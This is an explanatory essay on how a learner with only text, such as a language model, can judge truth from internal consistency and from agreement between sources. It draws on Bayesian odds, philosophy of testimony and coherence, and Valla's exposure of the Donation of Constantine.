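# Judging whether text is true from consistency and source comparison alone

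## The problem for a learner that has only text

A text-only learner is a person or machine whose only evidence about the world is text. It reads encyclopedias, newspapers, novels and hoaxes, and cannot check any of them against the world directly. Historians are close to this position when every witness to an event is dead and only documents survive. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fits the description more fully, at least while its developers train it on text alone. A text-only learner can still look for contradictions within a text and compare one source with another, a source being any author, publication or document that makes claims. From those comparisons it can try to work out which sources to trust. Finding out how well these checks identify the truth, and where they fail, takes probability theory, philosophy and experiment.

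Philosophers study the everyday version of this problem under the name of testimony. They ask when a person should believe something merely because somebody else has said it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly, so their word alone seems a weak reason to believe something. Yet nearly everybody relies on what others say. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, quoted in the same entry, observed that most people have not checked the geography of the world for themselves, or made the observations that show the lights in the sky are immensely distant.

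The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes two classic eighteenth-century accounts of why people trust what others tell them. David Hume held that people trust reports because they have seen earlier reports match the facts. If a speaker, or people like the speaker, have usually been right about such things, the hearer infers that the speaker is probably right this time. Thomas Reid objected that children trust others before they have any such record. If trust came from experience, it would be weakest in childhood, but that is when it is strongest.

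Neither Hume's answer nor Reid's works unchanged for a learner that has only text. Hume's reasoning depends on past occasions when someone checked a report against what it described, but this learner has only ever compared reports with each other. Reid's natural trust at least gives it a starting point, but a learner that trusted every sentence in a library would soon believe many contradictions. Elizabeth Fricker's demand that a hearer monitor the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness is probably the part of the modern debate that applies best here. A reader can't monitor a face or voice, but can look for such signs in the text.

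### Three links from a text to the truth

Take a small library that holds an encyclopedia, a newspaper, Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories and a fan guide to those stories. Among its claims are that London lies on the Thames, that Holmes lives in Baker Street, and that a snake can climb a bell-rope, as one does in the story "The Speckled Band". To get from any of these printed sentences to a fact about the world, a reader has to rely on three links:

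1. *Sincerity.* The author believes what the text says.
2. *Competence.* The author is right about the author's world, which is the world the author lived in, whatever world the text describes.
3. *Shared world.* The author's world is also the learner's world, the one about which the learner wants true beliefs.

The shared-world assumption is that the third link holds, or more exactly that the author's world and the learner's world are the same in the respects that matter.

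Any one of the three links can fail while the other two hold. A novelist who knows Baker Street well and lives in the same world as the reader may still write a sentence about it without believing it. Sincerity here means only believing what one writes, so the novelist lacks it just as a hoaxer does, even though the novelist deceives nobody. A reporter who prints a wrong casualty figure in good faith is sincere and fails only on competence.

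Even an honest, accurate text can mislead a reader whose world differs from the writer's. Jennifer Lackey, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, imagines an extraterrestrial who drops what appears to be a diary in English about events on its home planet. Lackey argues that the finder needs some positive reason before believing it, since the finder cannot tell whether the writing really is English, or whether it is ironic. Critics report the opposite intuition. But suppose that the alien is honest and a careful observer. Every entry about the planet's two moons is then true of that planet, but a reader who applies it to the Earth ends up with a false belief. Similarly, a street directory from 1892 may have been accurate in its year and still mislead someone who uses it now. The writer and reader need to share a world only in the respects that matter, so the same directory remains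 a good guide to which river runs through the city.

A broken link removes a text's support for a claim but does not make the claim false. The Holmes stories also feature the Thames, a real river, so a learner that rejected everything in a work of fiction would reject many true claims.

Each of the three claims tests a different link. The claim that Holmes lives in Baker Street tests sincerity, and the fan guide makes this test harder because its author is sincere and careful, yet writes "Holmes lives in Baker Street" as flatly as the encyclopedist writes about the Thames. The sentence is shorthand for "in the stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street", which is true, but nothing on the page shows that it is shorthand, and a learner that merely counted books would find two in agreement. The Cardiff University blog Open for Debate's *Truth, fiction and LLMs* (2024) distinguishes what is true in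 a fiction from what a reader can find out about the world through one. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats unqualified statements of this kind, such as one that places the fictional city of Quahog in Rhode Island, as neither true nor false, because they refer to things that do not exist. Others would call them false. The disagreement makes little difference for the learner, since on either view no such detective lives at the address.

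The snake may be a failure of competence. Conan Doyle made up the murder, but he presumably did not think he was making up the powers of snakes, and he may just have been wrong about them (the philosopher David Lewis made the case well known). That is a guess about his state of mind. If he knew better and did not care, the failure was one of sincerity, and a reader cannot tell which it was from the story alone.

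Nobody seriously doubts that the encyclopedist believed London lies on the Thames and was in a position to know. But it is still an open question whether the London in these books is the learner's London. This doubt is more serious for a learner that has only ever had the library than for a human reader, who can take a train to London.

### What the existence of a text is evidence of

The learner has never observed the Thames. It has observed that there is an encyclopedia with a certain sentence in it, and it can ask what kind of world would produce such a book. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a degree of belief, turns this question into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds:

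posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the evidence comes in. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls "likelihood" an unfortunate choice of term. A likelihood measures how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence, not how likely the hypothesis is.

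Suppose the learner knows that London lies on one of five English rivers and has no reason to favour any of them. The odds on the Thames are then 1 to 4. The learner reads in the encyclopedia that London lies on the Thames. Suppose an entry of that length would contain this sentence 60% of the time if it were true and 3% of the time if it were false (the numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 60/3, or 20. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83%. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* stresses that only the ratio matters, so 20% and 1% would have moved the odds just as far.

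The 3% covers a failure of any of the three links. If London is not on the Thames, the sentence could be in the book because somebody invented it, an honest author was mistaken, or the author lived in a world where it was true. The learner might put 1% on invention, 1.5% on error and 0.5% on a different world. Further reading can reduce the shares for invention and error, for instance if a newspaper that did not copy from the encyclopedia reports a flood on the Thames in London. The share for a different world is harder to reduce, because some pairs of worlds might produce exactly the same library.

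The same rule works for the Holmes stories without any special provision for fiction. Conan Doyle would have written that Holmes lives in Baker Street whether or not a real detective of that name had rooms there, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. To reason like this, the learner must already have worked out that the book is a collection of stories. It also needs percentages to work with, and everything it knows about how often encyclopedists err comes from other books. The rule is only a way to combine such estimates once the learner has them.

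### Predicting a sentence and believing it

A language model learns from text by a procedure defined without reference to the world or to authors. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position, the model receives the tokens so far and gives a probability for every possible next token, written as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The usual penalty, which training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If "London lies on the" is followed by "Thames", a model that gave "Thames" a probability of 0.5 receives a penalty of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 receives about 0.11. Developers repeat this over an enormous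 amount of text.

The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. A model is rewarded as much for predicting "Baker Street" after "Sherlock Holmes lives in" as for predicting "Thames" after "London lies on the". *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) illustrates this with two prompts. One is about the first person to walk on the Moon, and the right continuation is "Neil Armstrong". The other is about where Frodo Baggins, the hero of Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, went home to, and the right continuation is "the Shire". To a human reader, the first is about the physical world and the second is about an imaginary one. The two do not differ at the level of what the bare model does, which is generate probable sequences of words.

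So a model can predict a false sentence very well without believing it, much as a historian of astronomy can finish Ptolemy's sentences without thinking that the Sun goes round the Earth. Andreas created a small version of this situation using an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one unnamed author. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them.

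The articles that the network then produced contradicted one another, but each was about as consistent as its supposed author would have made it. Of these articles, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and the remaining 36% only the type that believes everything. Halfway through an article, a simple linear readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time, so it had learned which type of author believes which propositions. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on authors who disagree to hold, as a whole, beliefs of its own about the propositions they dispute. That seems right for the toy encyclopedia, where the training text favors neither set of propositions. Real text might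 well differ, since much of it reports on the same world.

### What "belief" means for a model

Shanahan went further, arguing that a bare language model does not really know anything because it has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words. Readers took this for a claim about what such machines fundamentally are. Shanahan (2024) replied in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. He argues that the word originally applies to creatures that can go and find things out. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, which a simple chatbot cannot do. The word fits better as a system gains images, web searches or a robot body. This is a fair description of the text-only learner's handicap, but it leaves open what to call the state of such a learner when it acts on one claim rather than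 its rival.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition close to one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes a claim if it consistently produces that claim, or text that agrees with it, in reply to direct questions. This is easy to test, but the standard is too low, because any model that has learned the fan guide will answer "Baker Street" every time. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should also use that temperature when asked to program a smart oven, and should stand by it when challenged. They also check whether the model represents the claim internally the way it represents things it learned in ordinary training.

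Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, count a model as believing a fact when it behaves as if it does. They put a false fact into the instructions that precede a conversation and score an answer as a failure if it attributes the fact to those instructions. "According to the stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street" would rightly fail in the same way, because it reports a claim without adopting it.

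As a working definition, therefore, a model believes a claim if it uses the claim as its own in its answers and reasoning, including on questions that never mention the claim. Some philosophers will find this definition too weak. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a mind can represent something without believing it, and that belief is distinguished by its standard of correctness, under which a belief that is not true is defective. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like state inside a model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The working definition relies mostly on use. It can't reasonably require each belief to be accurate, because much of the interest is in whether a learner has come to believe something false.

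There is also some evidence that the word "belief" is useful for describing language models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could explain a model's behaviour. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and which way a social science experiment came out. They asked the model about each case in 16 differently worded ways, some requesting probabilities and others decisions or bets. They then inferred the hidden number from one kind of response and used it to predict the other. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse. All three settings involve a yes-or-no unknown, so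 the result may not apply to everything people call belief, but within them the stronger models' answers and choices seem to come from a common estimate.

Sutradhar and Roger test directly whether a model can tell fictional things from real ones. They give the model a name, ask whether the thing is real or fictional, and measure the probability that its next word is "real". They do this for 24 real entities and 24 fictional ones, including Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels. Their starting model, Qwen3-8B, is small by current standards, but it separates the two groups well. Its training text must have included many sentences that present Hogwarts as a real place, and it can presumably continue such sentences easily, yet when asked, it answers that Hogwarts is fictional.

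## Testing a text against itself and against what is already accepted

The most direct way to test a document using only texts is to look for mistakes in it. Two of its sentences may contradict each other, or its dates and ages may not add up. It may contain an anachronism, a word or thing that did not yet exist at the document's supposed date. It may also conflict with something the learner already has good reason to believe. Historians have long used all of these checks, and one famous forgery fails all of them.

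### How Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine purports to be a decree in which the Roman emperor Constantine grants Rome, Italy and the western provinces to Pope Sylvester I and his successors. Almost everyone accepted it as genuine from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it. Lorenzo Valla, an Italian humanist, attacked it in 1440. He was not neutral, since he worked for a king who was competing with the Pope for Italian territory. Christopher Coleman, introducing his translation of Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (1922), notes that Nicholas of Cusa had covered part of the same ground some seven years earlier. But Valla was the first to make effective use of how words change their meaning over time, and his treatise convinced the world at large that the decree was forged.

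The clearest contradiction in the decree is that it ranks the church of a city Constantine had not yet built. Valla points out, in the text reproduced by Project Gutenberg, that the decree gives the Pope supremacy over four other great churches, including that of Constantinople. Near the end of the same decree, Constantine announces that he is going to build a city in the East and name it after himself.

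The timing is wrong as well. The decree is set in the first few days after Constantine's baptism, yet the Senate, the nobles and all the people have already joined him in making it. Valla asks how everybody could have agreed within three days. He adds that in the life of Sylvester, which defenders of the Donation cited as its source, for a long time no senator was willing to become a Christian.

The document also contains anachronisms. Constantine consults his "satraps", a title that Valla could not remember reading for any Roman official. He gives away a diadem of gold and gems, although a diadem in his day was a band of cloth. He makes clergymen "patricians", as if this were a rank to which someone could be promoted. Later scholars used the same kind of evidence to date the forgery. According to Coleman's introduction to Valla, several of these usages are typical of the papal office in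 the eighth century, and the wording as a whole points most strongly to the time of Paul I, pope from 757 to 767.

Valla's point about satraps is an argument from silence, and its strength depends on how much he had read. Suppose that 5% of Roman official documents would have mentioned satraps if the title had been in use. A reader of 20 such documents would still have a 36% chance of finding no mention of it (0.95²⁰), while a reader of 100 would have about a 0.6% chance. A text-only learner with a very large library can use this check well if it has the date of each text.

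Finally, Valla compared the Donation with what everybody already accepted about the period. Historians named Rome's consuls and even its minor magistrates, but nobody could name one governor Sylvester appointed or one war he fought. Valla owned many gold coins of Constantine and later emperors, but nobody had ever reported a coin from those centuries that a pope had struck as ruler of Rome. A text-only learner could make the same argument from a catalogue of coins.

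Not all of Valla's arguments have lasted. Roger Pearse, who does not claim to be a scholar, reviewed them in 2001 in the Tertullian Project's *The Donation of Constantine* and found the core of the case still sound. He thought the mistake about patricians and consuls was too glaring to explain away. But a defender could blame a careless copyist for the satraps and Constantine's secretary for the biblical phrasing. Valla's argument that Constantine had made his gifts to an earlier pope relied on a document that was itself a forgery. A text-only learner faces the same risk, because it can check a new text only against other texts, which may also be forged.

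An anachronism shows that a document was not written when it claims to have been, but what the document says may still be true. Constantine might have given away Italy in a deed that was later lost, even if the surviving deed is forged. Pearse speculates that the forger had heard the story, believed it, and wrote the document to supply the missing proof. Valla's evidence against the gift itself is the coins and the fact that the historians don't mention it.

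### What a contradiction proves

If two claims contradict each other, at least one of them is false, and a reader can see this without any knowledge of the world. But consistency does not prove that claims are true. For example, ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, all of them consistent, but only one set is entirely correct.

A contradiction doesn't show which claim is wrong. If a biography gives a man's birth year as 1850 and his age in 1885 as thirty, the birth year, the age or the later date could be wrong. The learner may also have misunderstood the text by confusing two men of the same name. It can still limit its confidence immediately. The probabilities of two contradictory claims cannot add up to more than 1, so if the learner gives one of them 0.7, it can give the other at most 0.3.

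A contradiction also doesn't show that a whole account is invented, because honest writers contradict themselves too. Mary McCarthy added notes to the chapters of her memoir *Memories of a Catholic Girlhood* (1957), pointing out where she had got things wrong or was no longer sure. When an honest memoir gives two versions of an event, one of them is often true. Dr Watson, the fictional narrator of most of the Sherlock Holmes stories, was shot in Afghanistan, in the shoulder according to *A Study in Scarlet* but in the leg according to *The Sign of the Four*. Both versions are false, but a reader couldn't tell that from the contradiction alone.

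### When consistency is evidence

Consistency is evidence when honest accounts are consistent more often than invented ones. Someone describing a real journey is mostly consistent without trying, because the events fitted together before anyone described them, while someone making one up has to remember what he said earlier.

Suppose an account has ten pairs of statements that can be checked for contradictions, and each pair is consistent with probability 0.98 in an honest report and 0.80 in an invented one. If the pairs are independent, the chance that all ten are consistent is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, for the honest report and 0.80¹⁰, or about 0.11, for the invented one. Finding all ten consistent therefore favours honesty by a likelihood ratio of about 7.6. A learner that started at even odds should now be about 88% confident that the account is honest, while one that started at odds of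 1 to 100 should be only about 7% confident.

The same assumptions show what happens if some of the connections fail:

| Connections that fail | Probability if honest | Probability if invented | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.11 | 7.6 |
| One | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Two | 0.015 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

So a single slip like Watson's is weak evidence of invention, while two slips favour it by about twenty to one. The second figure depends heavily on the slips being independent. In a real memoir, one misremembered year can make five dates wrong, and those five errors should count as little more than one.

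The ratio also depends on how careful the inventor is. Against a novelist whose connections each hold with probability 0.97, ten connections that hold give a ratio of only about 1.1. The calculation bears only on whether somebody made the account up. An honest witness who misunderstood what he saw may still give an entirely consistent account.

An editor can remove this evidence without making the text more accurate. Suppose an editor reads both accounts before publication and repairs nine contradictions out of ten. Each connection now holds with probability 0.998 in the honest report and 0.98 in the invention, so ten successes give a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If the editor catches every contradiction, the ratio is exactly 1. Conan Doyle's publisher could have moved Watson's wound to the shoulder in both books, but Watson would still have been fictional. In an honest memoir, an editor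 who doesn't know which version is true may well keep the wrong one. A learner should therefore give more weight to consistency in unrevised letters and diaries than in a published book, provided it can distinguish them.

### Can a fairy tale be as coherent as a history?

Some philosophers have held that truth is coherence, so that a claim is true if it fits with the right body of other claims. Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, thought this absurd. In *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934), he argued that if coherence were the general criterion of truth, a fairy story without contradictions would be as true as a historical report or a chemistry textbook. Its author could avoid any clash with ordinary descriptions of the world by setting it on a distant star, or could insist that everybody else's descriptions give way to his. When statements conflict, there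 are several ways to restore consistency by dropping some of them, and the results contradict one another.

Bertrand Russell had already made a similar objection. William Stubbs was a bishop and respected Victorian historian who died in 1901, but the false claim "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" is consistent with some set of claims. The Philosophers' Magazine describes this "Bishop Stubbs objection" as the standard one. In *What Is Truth?*, Russell also imagined a novelist skilled enough to invent a past for the world that fits everything people now know but is quite different from what happened. This invented past is the harder case for a text-only learner, because the kind of check Valla used would find nothing wrong with it.

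Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, say they believe that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the theory as people now understand it, although their paper does not try to prove this. A defender of the theory can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains, that truth is coherence with what people actually believe, and nobody believes the set of claims in which a bishop hangs. That may rescue the definition, but it is little use to a text-only learner, who is still deciding what to believe and can't tell from a printed sentence whether its author believed it.

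The learner only needs coherence to be a sign of truth, not what truth *is*. Russell's *James's Conception of Truth* (1910) illustrates the difference while criticizing a different theory. To find out whether a library has a book, a reader looks in the catalogue. But "the book is in the library" means that it is somewhere on the shelves, and the catalogue may be wrong.

Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that coherence can be a test of truth only if truth itself consists in coherence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, if truth were agreement with outside facts, nothing would guarantee that a coherent set of beliefs matched those facts. Nicholas Rescher replied that this rules out coherence as a test only if the test has to be infallible. That seems right, since a test with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 is useful even though it is fallible.

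Blanshard's answer to the fairy tale is more helpful. In *The Nature of Thought* he held that only one system is true, the one that coherently includes everything, so the theory does not make every consistent story true. This is good advice for a reader even if it fails as a definition. The Holmes stories are easier to believe alone than alongside the rest of the library, where no newspaper of the period reports his trials and the encyclopedia lists him as a Conan Doyle character. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two systems could be equally large, and Russell's novelist could presumably write one of them.

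A related worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls the isolation objection, is that if beliefs are justified only by other beliefs, the whole set might be coherent and yet have no contact with the world. Laurence BonJour tried to meet this objection in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) by requiring input from observation. Some beliefs come to a person without inference or choice, as when someone looks up and finds himself believing that there is a red book on the desk. BonJour held that a system of beliefs about the world must treat a reasonable variety of these spontaneous beliefs as highly reliable, and must stay coherent over the long run as more of them arrive. Someone inventing a fairy tale can keep it coherent without accepting any such input. BonJour later gave up the coherence theory, but his requirement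 is still worth applying to a text-only learner.

The learner meets part of BonJour's requirement. It does not choose what the next page contains, so its beliefs about what is printed there are involuntary. Those beliefs can also conflict with a false theory. A learner that had accepted the Donation of Constantine as genuine would expect the next coin catalogue to list coins of Pope Sylvester, and would not find them.

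These are observations of sentences, though, and to learn about the Thames from a sentence, the learner still has to trust the people who wrote and printed it. BonJour would let the learner justify that trust from within its own system, much as a person justifies trust in eyesight using other beliefs about eyes and light, so the learner meets his standard, at least formally. But a red book can cause a person who sees it to believe it is there, without any author's help, whereas everything that reaches the learner has passed through somebody who could have made it up.

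Schlick thought that a statement's standing depends on its origin, so he would probably not have accepted agreement between texts as enough to judge truth. In his view, people accept geography from books because they know how such statements come about, and agreement among many books matters only for that reason. Even a sentence recording that a named scientist made a certain observation could be a lie or a misprint. A learner that has only text can learn only from other texts how people compile encyclopedias. It therefore seems to have real observational input about texts, but input about the world only to the extent that the world helped determine what people wrote.

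### Surprising reports and Hume's rule

Valla's argument from the coins and histories relied on the gift being too unlikely, given everything else, for one document to establish it. David Hume gave the best-known general version of this argument in "Of Miracles", a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He wrote that testimony is enough to establish a miracle only if its being false would be more miraculous than the event. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio of the testimony has to exceed the prior odds against the event. Suppose an event has a prior probability of one in a million, and a report of it is 1,000 times more probable if it happened than if it didn't. The posterior odds are then about 1 to 1,000, so the reader should still disbelieve the report.

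Richard Price, the minister who had arranged the publication of Bayes' theorem, objected in 1767 that people rightly believe very improbable reports all the time. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery, readers believe it even though the odds against that number were enormous. Suppose there are a million tickets, the newspaper prints the correct number 99% of the time, and its mistakes are equally likely to be any of the 999,999 wrong numbers. The chance of its printing this particular number by mistake is then about one in a hundred million. That is small enough to offset the one-in-a-million chance that this number won, so the reader should be 99% confident in the report, which matches the newspaper's accuracy.

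But Price's example does not support most miracle stories. A misprint is no more likely to produce one ticket number than another, whereas people who invent or exaggerate are drawn to marvels, as Hume himself stressed. The important question is how easily this particular claim could have appeared in print if it were false. Forgers had an obvious reason to write that an emperor had given Italy to the Pope, and much less reason to make up what he paid for lamp oil.

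Hume's rule can lead people to reject true reports, as one of his own examples shows. An Indian prince who had never seen water freeze refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume says the prince reasoned justly, since nothing in his experience resembled it, but the accounts were true. A text-only learner that follows the rule will make the same mistake whenever something real is unlike what it has read before, so a language model can dismiss true news.

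We can roughly estimate the loss. If 100 of 10,000 surprising claims are true, and a source prints each true claim with probability 0.6 and each false one with probability 0.03, it will print about 60 true claims and 297 false ones. Each printed claim then has about a 17% chance of being true, so a learner that disbelieves all of them is right about five times out of six but misses all 60 true ones. No better rule is available from that source alone, but the learner can record the 17% instead of rounding it down to zero, so that further evidence can still raise the estimate. If the prince had put the probability of frost at exactly zero, no number of travellers could have persuaded him, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

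## When agreement between sources is evidence

A surprising claim that one source is too weak to establish may become credible when other sources make it too. For example, two medieval armies might have agreed a truce in one of 100 villages, and a learner with no reason to favour any village would give each a probability of 1%. Most of the chroniclers who name a village were probably guessing, but two of them name the same one. How much this agreement should raise that village's probability depends on how often chroniclers know the answer and whether one of these two had read the other.

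### How weak reports add up

In a simple model, each source knows the answer with probability r and reports it. Otherwise it guesses, choosing evenly among all N possible answers and ignoring the other sources. A guess can be right by luck, so a source names the correct village with probability r + (1 − r)/N. It names any particular wrong village with probability (1 − r)/N. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a single report:

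L = 1 + rN/(1 − r)

The prior odds on any village are 1 to N − 1. Because the sources work separately, their likelihood ratios multiply, so after k sources have named the same village:

posterior odds = Lᵏ/(N − 1)

With 100 villages and sources that know the answer one time in ten, L is about 12.1. The table shows the answer's probability after different numbers of agreeing reports.

| Agreeing reports | 100 answers, r = 0.1 | 100 answers, r = 0 | 2 answers, r = 0.1 |
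|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| One | 11% | 1% | 55% |
| Two | 60% | 1% | 60% |
| Three | 95% | 1% | 65% |

A single report of this kind is 89% likely to be wrong, but three that agree are 95% likely to be right. If two such sources answer 10,000 questions with 100 possible answers each, both will give the right answer about 119 times. They will give the same wrong answer only about 80 times, because there are 99 wrong answers and two guessers seldom choose the same one. So when the sources agree, they are right about 60% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, agreement between the same two sources would raise the probability that an answer is right only from 50% to 60%, because guessers agree half the time.

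Real guesses are often less evenly spread than this. Suppose one village is famous and half of all guessers name it, although the armies were no more likely to meet there than anywhere else. If two sources name the famous village, its probability rises only from 1% to about 1.5%. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the sources agree on something nobody would have guessed.

If r is zero, L is 1, and agreement is not evidence, however many sources agree. Two sources that guess at random would agree on about 100 of the 10,000 questions and be right on one of them.

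### Must each source already have some credibility?

The philosopher C. I. Lewis used this kind of reasoning in 1946. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he considered "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" and argued that, unless they are telling the truth, their agreement is about as unlikely as repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a very large number. But he also insisted that each report needs some credibility of its own. Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, quotes him as adding that a novel's coherence can never count at all towards accepting it as fact.

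BonJour, who was still defending the coherence theory in 1985, replied that Lewis's own example shows that no initial credibility is necessary. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave the truth as the only available explanation. He thought this held even for habitual liars, whose reports are much more likely to be false than true.

Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that BonJour's claim conflicts with probability theory. Write A for the claim, and E₁ and E₂ for two witnesses' reports of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument, these three conditions cannot all hold:

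1. *Independence.* Once it is settled whether A is true, one report makes the other neither more nor less likely. In symbols, P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and the same holds if A is false.
2. *No individual credibility.* Neither report alone changes the probability of A, so P(A | E₁) = P(A | E₂) = P(A).
3. *Agreement helps.* The two reports together raise it, so P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A).

If E₁ alone leaves the probability of A unchanged, then E₁ is equally likely whether A is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The same goes for E₂. Because E₁ and E₂ are independent, the learner can multiply the two ratios. The product is also 1, so E₁ and E₂ together leave the probability of A unchanged.

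It is easy to give witnesses credibility without noticing, which makes BonJour's claim tempting. Roche describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects and several witnesses who seem just as likely to be truth-tellers as liars. If they all independently accuse Smith, he looks guilty. But these witnesses already have credibility in Lewis's sense. If each liar chooses evenly among the nine false accusations, one accusation against Smith raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. An accusation would leave the probability unchanged only if the witness were nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, because a liar has nine false accusations to choose from.

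BonJour was right that a report can be much more likely false than true and still contribute something, as with the chronicles whose writers know the answer one time in ten. But he was wrong to think the same of witnesses whose reports are just as likely whether the claim is true or false. If independent witnesses who always lie accuse Smith, their reports show that he is innocent.

Huemer later changed his mind about what he had proved. In *Weak Bayesian coherentism* (2007), he argued that coherentists can reject assumptions behind the proof, and that two sources with no individual credibility can sometimes support a claim by agreeing on it. He gives a condition for this in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, his summary of a 2011 article. Given that one source has asserted the claim, the other must be more likely to assert it too if the claim is true than if it is false.

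Two rival newspapers that avoid repeating each other's inventions could meet this condition. Suppose that both print a true rumour 30% of the time, each prints it alone 20% of the time, and neither prints it 30% of the time. For a false rumour, the figures are 10%, 40% and 10%. Each newspaper then prints half of all true rumours and half of all false ones, so reading only one of them doesn't help you judge whether a rumour is true. But both print a rumour three times as often when it is true as when it is false.

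But both newspapers also stay silent three times as often when the rumour is true, so their joint silence supports it just as strongly. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* acknowledges that every example of this kind has the same strange consequence. To avoid it, Huemer redefines "no credibility" to mean that a report has no effect when the other source fails to make it. This seems to concede the point to Lewis. If a report makes no difference when the other source is silent and helps when the other source agrees, then it helps on average, so a learner that had read only that report should already be slightly more confident. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

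*Against Coherence*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Erik Olsson, explains that coherentists give up a central reason for holding their theory once they grant some beliefs about the world a credibility of their own. James Van Cleve argues in *Can Beliefs Be Justified through Coherence Alone?* that this initial credibility must be more than minimal. In the witness model, any r above zero is enough in principle. But if r is 0.001, it takes about 80 independent sources to reach 95%, and few historical questions have that many.

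A text-only learner therefore needs some reason to think its sources' answers depend on the truth before their agreement can help it. It can at least discover that the answers depend on something. Two sources with r = 0.1 agree on about 2% of questions with 100 possible answers, twice as often as guessers do, and the difference would be obvious over 10,000 questions. But two chroniclers who relied on the same forged charter would also agree more often than guessers.

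### Can a learner rank stories by their coherence?

Sources often make different claims that fit together. One chronicle may say that a bridge collapsed, and another that the army took a detour. In 1999, Tomoji Shogenji proposed to measure how well a set of claims fits together by comparing the probability that all of them are true with what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated:

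C(A₁, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) / (P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ))

If the collapse and the detour each have a prior probability of 0.1, and the probability that both happened is 0.05, then C is 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1), or 5. C is 1 for unrelated claims and below 1 for claims that make each other less likely. If two chronicles name the same village out of 100 equally likely ones, C is 100, and if a third chronicle also names it, C rises to 10,000.

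A rival measure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to David Glass and Olsson, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It scores every case of complete agreement as 1, whether the sources agree on a village or only on a county. Olsson suggested that this measures how much sources agree, while Shogenji's formula measures how striking their agreement is.

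Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, because adding a claim can make a story more coherent but never more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one person who says that Tweety is a bird and another who says that Tweety cannot fly. The two claims fit together badly until a third person says that Tweety is a penguin, but all three claims together can't be more probable than the first two alone. Luc Bovens and Olsson answered that this ignores the evidence that the third report provides. The three claims given all three reports can be more probable than the first two claims given only the first two reports.

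Two later theorems, published by Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003 and by Olsson in 2005, were more damaging. They show that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set is the more probable. Both assume that the reports are independent, that each has some credibility, that the sources are equally reliable, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the reports say. Bovens and Hartmann also hold the prior probability of the whole set of claims fixed, while Olsson allows it to vary.

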